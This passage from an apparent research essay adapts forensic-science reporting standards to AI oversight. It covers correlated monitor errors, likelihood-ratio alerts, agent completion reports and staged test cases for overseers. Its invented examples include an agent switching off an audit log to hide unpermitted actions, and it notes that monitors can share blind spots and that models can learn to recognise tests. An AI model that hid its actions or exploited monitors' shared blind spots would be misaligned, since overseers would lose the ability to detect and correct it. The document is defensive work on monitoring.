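The figures of 0.26 and 0.36 come from Gorbett and colleagues, who gave 15 open models the same claims and used each model's internal activity to read whether it judged them true. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. These models were not monitoring for misbehaviour, and the errors of models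 that do may overlap more or less. But if the correlations were similar, choosing a second monitor from another family would raise the chance in the table only from 2.2% to 3.0%, far below 45%.

Adding more monitors may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Clean results can also be counted twice. If two monitors each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 30% get past both, and two monitors finding nothing is no more reassuring than one finding nothing.

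A developer can avoid the guesswork by testing the monitors as a pair. If 82% of known bad runs and 0.1% of known harmless ones trigger both monitors, a double alert has a likelihood ratio of 820, with no need to multiply the monitors' separate ratios. For example, the ratio of about 200 for Anthropic's two-stage Claude Code check came from error rates for both stages together. The test has to be large because double false alarms may be very rare.

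A developer who has no cases with known answers can still catch some shared errors by giving both monitors a statement and its opposite, such as "the user authorised this deletion" and "the user did not authorise this deletion". If both monitors label both statements true, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used this method with their models. It cannot detect a shared error when both monitors label the false statement true and the true statement false.

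### What to show a monitor, and what its report should list

The rule on task-relevant information applies fairly well to monitors. A monitor deciding whether a deletion was allowed needs the user's instructions but not another monitor's score. If it sees that a first monitor rated the run 97 out of 100, its own alert may repeat that rating, and the overseer will then have two alerts that reflect only one assessment.

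The agent's past conduct is a harder case. It is relevant to whether the run is bad, but an overseer may already have used it to raise the prior odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the monitor also raised its score because of that record, the overseer would count it twice. Either can account for the record, as long as the other is told.

Developers can repeat an analysis more easily than forensic laboratories can. An examiner who has heard about a confession cannot forget it, and a post-mortem changes the body. A developer can run a second monitor twice on the same unchanged log, once without the first monitor's alert and once with it, and report both scores. If the score rises from 40 to 95 when the alert is included, the overseer knows that the alert caused the increase.

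Reports also need to list the input the monitor received. Under the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Documentation, Case Record and Report Contents* (2015), a forensic report should describe the methods and materials used and include any conflicting results, and the records should be detailed enough for another analyst to evaluate all the work. According to a Department of Justice summary of comments on the draft, one commenter wanted reports to include everything the analyst knew at each step, relevant or not. That would be a heavy burden for a busy laboratory, but software can save a monitor's complete input automatically. Conflicting results need to be reported even when the analyst thinks they are unimportant. Williams left out Harry's test results because he had decided they were unimportant, and the Court of Appeal summed up the danger as "If I can discount it, nobody else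 need consider it".

For the two alerts above, if testing showed that the second monitor always repeats the first, the report could read:

> **Two monitors flagged this run, but their alerts count as one finding** because both use the same base model and flagged the same runs in tests. Together, the alerts raise the chance that this run is bad from 0.01% to about 0.9%. Each monitor received the full log and the user's instructions, but not the other's score or the agent's past record.

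If a report names the base model, the overseer can see one likely cause of shared errors, but different names do not prove that two monitors' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet they found that the two gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Only testing the two monitors on the same runs would reveal such an overlap.

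## Writing the report and testing whether overseers understand it

Forensic standards list what a report has to contain, and most of the list suits reports on AI systems. But readers can misunderstand even a complete report, so the designer also has to test it on the people who will use it.

### What forensic standards require

The International Organization for Standardization published two relevant parts of its forensic standard, ISO 21043, in June 2025. In part 4, on interpretation, ISO (2025) tells examiners to record the observations, data and methods behind an opinion, along with known limitations and sources of error. In part 5, on reporting, ISO (2025) forbids them to go beyond what the available information can support. The 2015 European guideline from ENFSI, the network of forensic institutes, requires laboratories to label the section that evaluates the evidence, so that nobody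 confuses it with investigative leads. The Forensic Science Regulator gives the most detailed list for England and Wales. Together they ask for five main things:

| Content | Forensic source | Equivalent in a report on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The rival claims | ISO, ENFSI, Forensic Science Regulator | The suspected problem and an innocent explanation |
| The information relied on | ISO, Forensic Science Regulator | The logs, instructions and other input |
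| The strength of the evidence | ISO, ENFSI, Forensic Science Regulator | A likelihood ratio from tests |
| The scale behind any phrase | Forensic Science Regulator | The range of ratios that the phrase stands for |
| The limitations | ISO, Forensic Science Regulator | What nobody checked, and how the tests differ from real use |

The Forensic Science Regulator has examiners match the precision of a likelihood ratio to the data behind it. With a large, relevant dataset, an examiner gives two significant figures, so 204 becomes 200. With limited data, the examiner gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", and the phrase that corresponds to it. An examiner with only experience to go on uses a phrase and warns that other experts may disagree. *Current state*, an article on how DNA gets transferred between people and objects, notes that under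 the stricter European guideline, examiners who cannot assign a number should make no assessment. The regulator's approach suits AI oversight better, since an overseer can investigate a vague warning.

The regulator also distinguishes facts from opinions. "I found none of the material" is a fact, but "none of the material was present" might not be. In an agent's report, "412 tests passed" is a fact that software can copy from the test log, while "the change broke nothing" is the agent's opinion.

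Part 4 of the ISO standard also permits categorical opinions, such as "this gun fired the bullet", if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any other explanation. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, object that this brings back the claims of certainty that likelihood ratios were supposed to replace. If the observations are impossible under every alternative, the likelihood ratio is infinite. To justify that, the examiner would have to rule out every other gun in the world, but in practice examiners dismiss most guns without considering them. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to a monitor's alert that reports "confirmed sabotage".

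Part 5 lets a laboratory leave known limitations out of a report if the report says they are available on request, but overseers with hundreds of reports to read will rarely ask for them. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, a statement by the Forensic Anthropology Society of Europe, has a better rule for such overseers. It says a report should address significant limitations but need not discuss every possible source of uncertainty.

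### Whether to print the whole verbal scale

Forensic bodies disagree about whether a report that uses a phrase from a scale should also print the full scale. The Forensic Science Regulator wants the report to show the whole scale and where the conclusion falls on it, because readers may not understand the words as the examiner intended. The anthropologists treat a glossary of the levels as optional. Marquis and colleagues advise against printing the scale.

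The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Marquis and colleagues see advantages in printing the scale when a report gives no number, and the regulator prefers a calculated number to a phrase when there are enough data. A report therefore needs the scale if it gives only a phrase, but can omit it if it gives a reliable number. This is consistent with the earlier experiment on the weak-evidence effect.

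The regulator also warns against converting a phrase back into a number. So if a monitor reports that its findings are "much more probable" under one explanation, a program that combines alerts should not replace the phrase with 500 and multiply that by the numbers from other alerts.

### An agent's report on finished work

Suppose an online shop's payment program charges customers twice if they reload the page, and a coding agent has to fix it. With invented figures, its report could read:

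> **Task:** Stop the payment program from charging customers twice when they reload the page.
>
> **Information used:** The bug report, the program's code and a test copy of the shop, which cannot process refunds.
>
> **Checked:** Reloading the page caused a second charge in all 40 trials before the change and in none of the 3,000 trials after it. All 412 existing tests passed, and the agent did not edit them. The test software recorded these results.
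>
> **Conclusions:**
> - *Reloading the page no longer causes a second charge for card payments.* The agent is 97% sure. When it has been at least 95% sure of similar claims, it has been right in 188 of 200 cases (94%).
> - *Refunds still work.* The agent is 80% sure. When it has been 75% to 85% sure of similar claims, it has been right in 66 of 110 cases (60%).
>
> **Chance that both conclusions are right:** No more than about 60%.
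>
> **Not checked:** Bank transfers and the program's behavior in heavy traffic.
>
> **Most useful next check:** Refunding one payment in the live shop would take about five minutes. The agent does not have permission to do this.

The case for most of these fields is based on reasoning. The task and the information used show the overseer what the agent was trying to do and what it could not see. The counts matter because even 3,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. If customers reload the page 100,000 times a month, that rate could mean 100 double charges.

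Some experimental evidence supports including an AI's past record in the report. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect on whether people accepted its answers than its stated confidence did. A printed record gives overseers some of the information they would otherwise have to learn from experience, though reading about past results may affect them less than seeing those results firsthand.

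Separate figures for the conclusions show that refunds are the weak point, which an overall confidence of 90% would hide. The 60% limit follows from logic, because the two conclusions cannot both be right more often than the weaker one is. Multiplying 94% by 60% gives 56%, but that is the chance that both are right only if their errors are independent. The last two fields, also based on reasoning, show the overseer what the agent's assurances don't cover and where five minutes of checking would help most.

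### A monitor's alert

Suppose another agent has to move old files to cheaper storage. A monitor notices that it switched off the audit log, the record of who has opened or changed each file. The alert, again with invented figures, could read:

> **This finding makes hidden misconduct more likely, but most alerts like this one are false.**
>
> **Observed behaviour:** The agent switched off the audit log at 02:14, moved 1,900 files, and switched the log on again at 02:25.
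>
> **Suspected problem:** The agent wanted to hide something it had no permission to do.
>
> **Innocent explanation:** The agent wanted to speed up the transfer, because logging slows it down.
>
> **Strength:** An alert like this is about 200 times as likely in a run with hidden misconduct as in a harmless run.
>
> **Base rate:** People read 24,000 storage runs in full and found hidden misconduct in 12, or about 1 in 2,000.
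>
> **Resulting probability:** The chance that this alert is real is about 9%, with a plausible range of 5% to 17%. Of every 66 alerts like it, about 6 are real and 60 are false.
>
> **Test record:** The monitor raised this kind of alert in 120 of 200 staged runs with hidden misconduct and in 30 of 10,000 harmless storage runs. Real misconduct may be harder to spot than staged misconduct.
>
> **Information used:** The monitor saw the user's instructions and the agent's full log, but not the agent's past record or any other monitor's score.
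>
> **What would settle the matter:** Asking the storage team whether it had planned to switch off the log that night would take two minutes. If it had not, comparing the storage provider's own access records with the agent's instructions would take 30 minutes.

The ratio of 200 comes from the test record and is 60% divided by 0.3%. In 20,000 runs, about 10 would involve hidden misconduct. Of those, 6 would trigger the alert, and so would about 60 of the harmless runs. The range of 5% to 17% allows for chance in the test results and the base rate, but not for differences between staged and real misconduct.

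Experiments support some of these fields, but none has tested the whole alert:

| Field | Reason to include it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | It gives the direction of the evidence before any detail | Reasoning by Marquis and colleagues |
| Observed behaviour | The overseer can judge the action as well as the monitor's opinion of it | An experiment with an AI puzzle partner, described below |
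| Suspected problem and innocent explanation | Evidence has a strength only in comparison with an alternative | Reasoning from Bayes' rule |
| Strength | An overseer who knows of a better base rate can reuse the ratio | Reasoning; mock jurors often gave ratios too little weight |
| Base rate | Without it, an overseer may assume even odds | Reasoning |
| Count of real and false alerts | People follow counts more easily than conditional probabilities | Experiments on problems such as medical tests |
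| Test record | It shows how much data the ratio has behind it | Experiments in which readers took the risk of laboratory error into account |
| Information used | It shows whether two alerts could repeat each other | Reasoning |
| What would settle the matter | Overseers, unlike jurors, can investigate | Reasoning |

*Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarises a workshop at which the statistician Hal Stern said that any assessment of evidence should include how uncertain the assessment itself is. The plausible range meets this requirement. According to the University of Dundee, forensic scientists have no systematic way to report the quality of the evidence behind their conclusions, whereas medical researchers grade it from "very low" to "high". Developers could grade their tests too, but "high quality" would be vague without published criteria.

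The innocent explanation needs the most care. When a suspect says nothing, the Forensic Science Regulator tells examiners to supply a reasonable alternative explanation, make clear that it is not the suspect's account, and offer to revisit the evaluation if the defence provides one. The regulator warns that using "the accusation is false" as the alternative can exaggerate the ratio. The alert has this weakness because its ratio of 200 compares misconduct with every kind of harmless storage run. If the monitor raised the alert in 3% of harmless runs that move more than 1,000 files, the ratio for runs of that size would be only 20, and the chance of misconduct would be about 1% instead of 9%. The developer should therefore compare misconduct with harmless runs that resemble this one as closely as the data allow.

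A suggested check is useful if its result could change what the overseer does. Suppose the storage team planned to switch off the log in 90% of false alerts and 10% of real ones. If the team says it planned this, the chance of misconduct falls from 9% to about 1%. If the team says it didn't, the chance rises to 47%, which easily justifies the 30-minute check.

### How far findings about jurors carry over

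Morrison and colleagues concluded that existing research does not show how best to present likelihood ratios even to jurors, and overseers work in different conditions.

If an overseer enters a different base rate, software can immediately recalculate the probability shown in the alert. This removes arithmetic errors, but Nance and Morris's chart did that too and did not help. An overseer who distrusts the ratio will also distrust any probability calculated from it.

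Overseers can also receive training, but a course may not be enough. Most of the Dutch forensic staff had taken one, yet the staff often accepted the prosecutor's fallacy. Practice on cases with known answers could work better, because overseers would find out when they were wrong.

Feedback from real work is the biggest difference, but it comes slowly when problems are rare. If 1 alert in 11 is real, about 35% of overseers will find no real problem in their first 11 alerts, and some may decide that the monitor is useless. A colleague who finds three in the same number of alerts may trust it too much. The developer can pool results from all the overseers, so the printed record is a better guide than any one person's early experience. Overseers get even less feedback on clean results, because people usually learn about a missed problem only if it causes visible harm.

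These advantages depend on the organisation. Osborne writes in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that people who oversee AI tools in forensic laboratories need the capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge those tools. An overseer who has two minutes per alert and no power to stop the agent may be worse placed than a juror, who hears both sides and can decide the case.

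### Overreliance and learning from experience

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people notice an AI's mistakes in a puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern and describes each piece to an AI model, which chooses from 24 pieces, many of them similar. The person cannot see which piece the AI picks. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who rated how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece and said how they would respond.

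People who saw only the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction, accepted 78% of the wrong choices. Their ratings distinguished right choices from wrong ones no better than chance. Other participants saw a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt whenever the choice was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

The 36% is a best case, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add the doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people deferred to the doubt without making better decisions. Another limitation is that the participants were judging recordings and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to describe what an AI did in enough detail for a person to recognise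 a mistake.

Poelitz and colleagues review earlier experiments that found similar limits. Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more incorrect advice. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. So a more cautious tone is not enough to prevent overreliance.

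It is harder to say whether people can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI. Rechkemmer and Yin's finding about observed accuracy suggests that overseers would start to rely less on an agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, if they see the outcomes. But they could accept fewer of its answers without learning that 95% means 80%. They might also need to learn one correction for bug fixes and another for database changes, then relearn both when the developer updates the model. Software can make these corrections from the agent's record, so there is little reason to make overseers remember them.

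A report's presentation can encourage overreliance too. At the workshop that Koch summarises, Judge J. Michael Ryan said that jurors may give a witness undue weight if the court calls them an "expert", and that some courts now say "specialized opinion witness" instead. Osborne worries that AI's polished writing makes incomplete reasoning seem complete. "Monitor alert" is a safer title for an AI report than "expert safety assessment", although no experiment described here tested such titles.

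### Testing a format before using it

A designer can test a report format by randomly assigning overseers to different versions of the report. Each overseer states the odds that the run is bad before and after reading it. The designer divides the later odds by the earlier odds to get the overseer's effective likelihood ratio, then compares that with the ratio in the report.

The test should include strong, moderate and weak evidence, as well as evidence that points towards innocence. Suppose the readers know that 5% of similar runs are bad:

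| Likelihood ratio in the report | Correct answer | Answer if the reader treats the ratio as the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 51% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 75% |
| 1/10 | 0.5% | 9% |

A test that used only the ratio of 500 would hardly detect the prosecutor's fallacy, because the correct and mistaken answers are so close. At ratios of 20 and 3, the two answers are far apart. The ratio of 3 can also reveal the weak-evidence effect, since a reader who answers below 5% has moved in the wrong direction. The last row tests whether readers lower their estimate when the evidence favours the agent. Some readers will start from a figure other than 5%, so the designer should calculate the correct answer from each reader's own starting odds.

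If the report prints the resulting probability, readers can answer correctly by copying it. The designer should therefore give some of them relevant information that the report lacks. In the storage example, the designer could tell them that this agent has hidden misconduct in about 1 in 200 of its runs. With a ratio of 200, the chance that it did so in this run is about 50%. Readers who still answer 9% have copied the figure without understanding how to update it.

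Designers should also ask readers what they would do next, because a reader can estimate the probability correctly and still shut down a harmless agent when a two-minute question to the storage team would have been enough.

Smaller improvements take more readers to detect. About 40 readers per version would give a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 64% to 32%, but detecting a fall from 17% to 13% would take about 1,250 per version. Most organisations can't recruit that many overseers, so their tests can identify serious misunderstandings but not small differences between wordings.

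### Adding known cases to live work

People may read more carefully during a test than in their normal work, so the designer should also measure how they handle alerts during normal work. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing forensic experts without their knowledge where possible, but recognises that this is difficult. AI developers can do it more easily by adding staged alerts with known answers to an overseer's queue. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced one of its testers' permission requests with a dangerous command.

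Staged cases should include misconduct about as often as real alerts do. If 6 of every 66 real alerts reveal misconduct, adding 6 staged cases of misconduct to those 66 raises the share from 9% to 17%, and overseers may learn to expect more misconduct than there is. To prevent this, the developer should stage ten harmless cases for every bad one. Overseers should know that some alerts are staged, but not which ones, and the developer has to cancel any action they take on a staged alert before it affects real work. Staged cases also have to look like real ones, or overseers will learn to recognise them, just as models can learn to recognise tests.

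The share of misconduct that gets stopped depends on both the monitor and the overseers. The monitor in the storage example flags 60% of runs with hidden misconduct. If overseers stop 12 of 20 staged cases, or 60%, the whole system stops about 36% of misconduct. If a clearer report raised the overseers' share to 16 of 20, or 80%, the system would stop 48%. Raising the monitor's sensitivity to 80% instead would produce the same gain. But the difference between 12 and 16 cases out of 20 could easily be due to chance, so the developer needs to collect results from many overseers or over several months. The developer should also count how often overseers stop harmless staged runs, because an overseer who stopped every run would catch all the staged misconduct without telling the two apart.

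### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these recommendations legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps the police evaluate the reliability of evidence. A monitor that watches a company's coding agent will usually fall outside this category.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must include the accuracy the provider has tested and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be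 able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Under the 2024 text, both articles were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for their deadline.

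Neither article prescribes a format for reporting uncertainty or a test of whether overseers understand it. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and argue that this is enough. Results from staged cases would be much better evidence that overseers can interpret the output, because they would show how often people stop the system when it is wrong.
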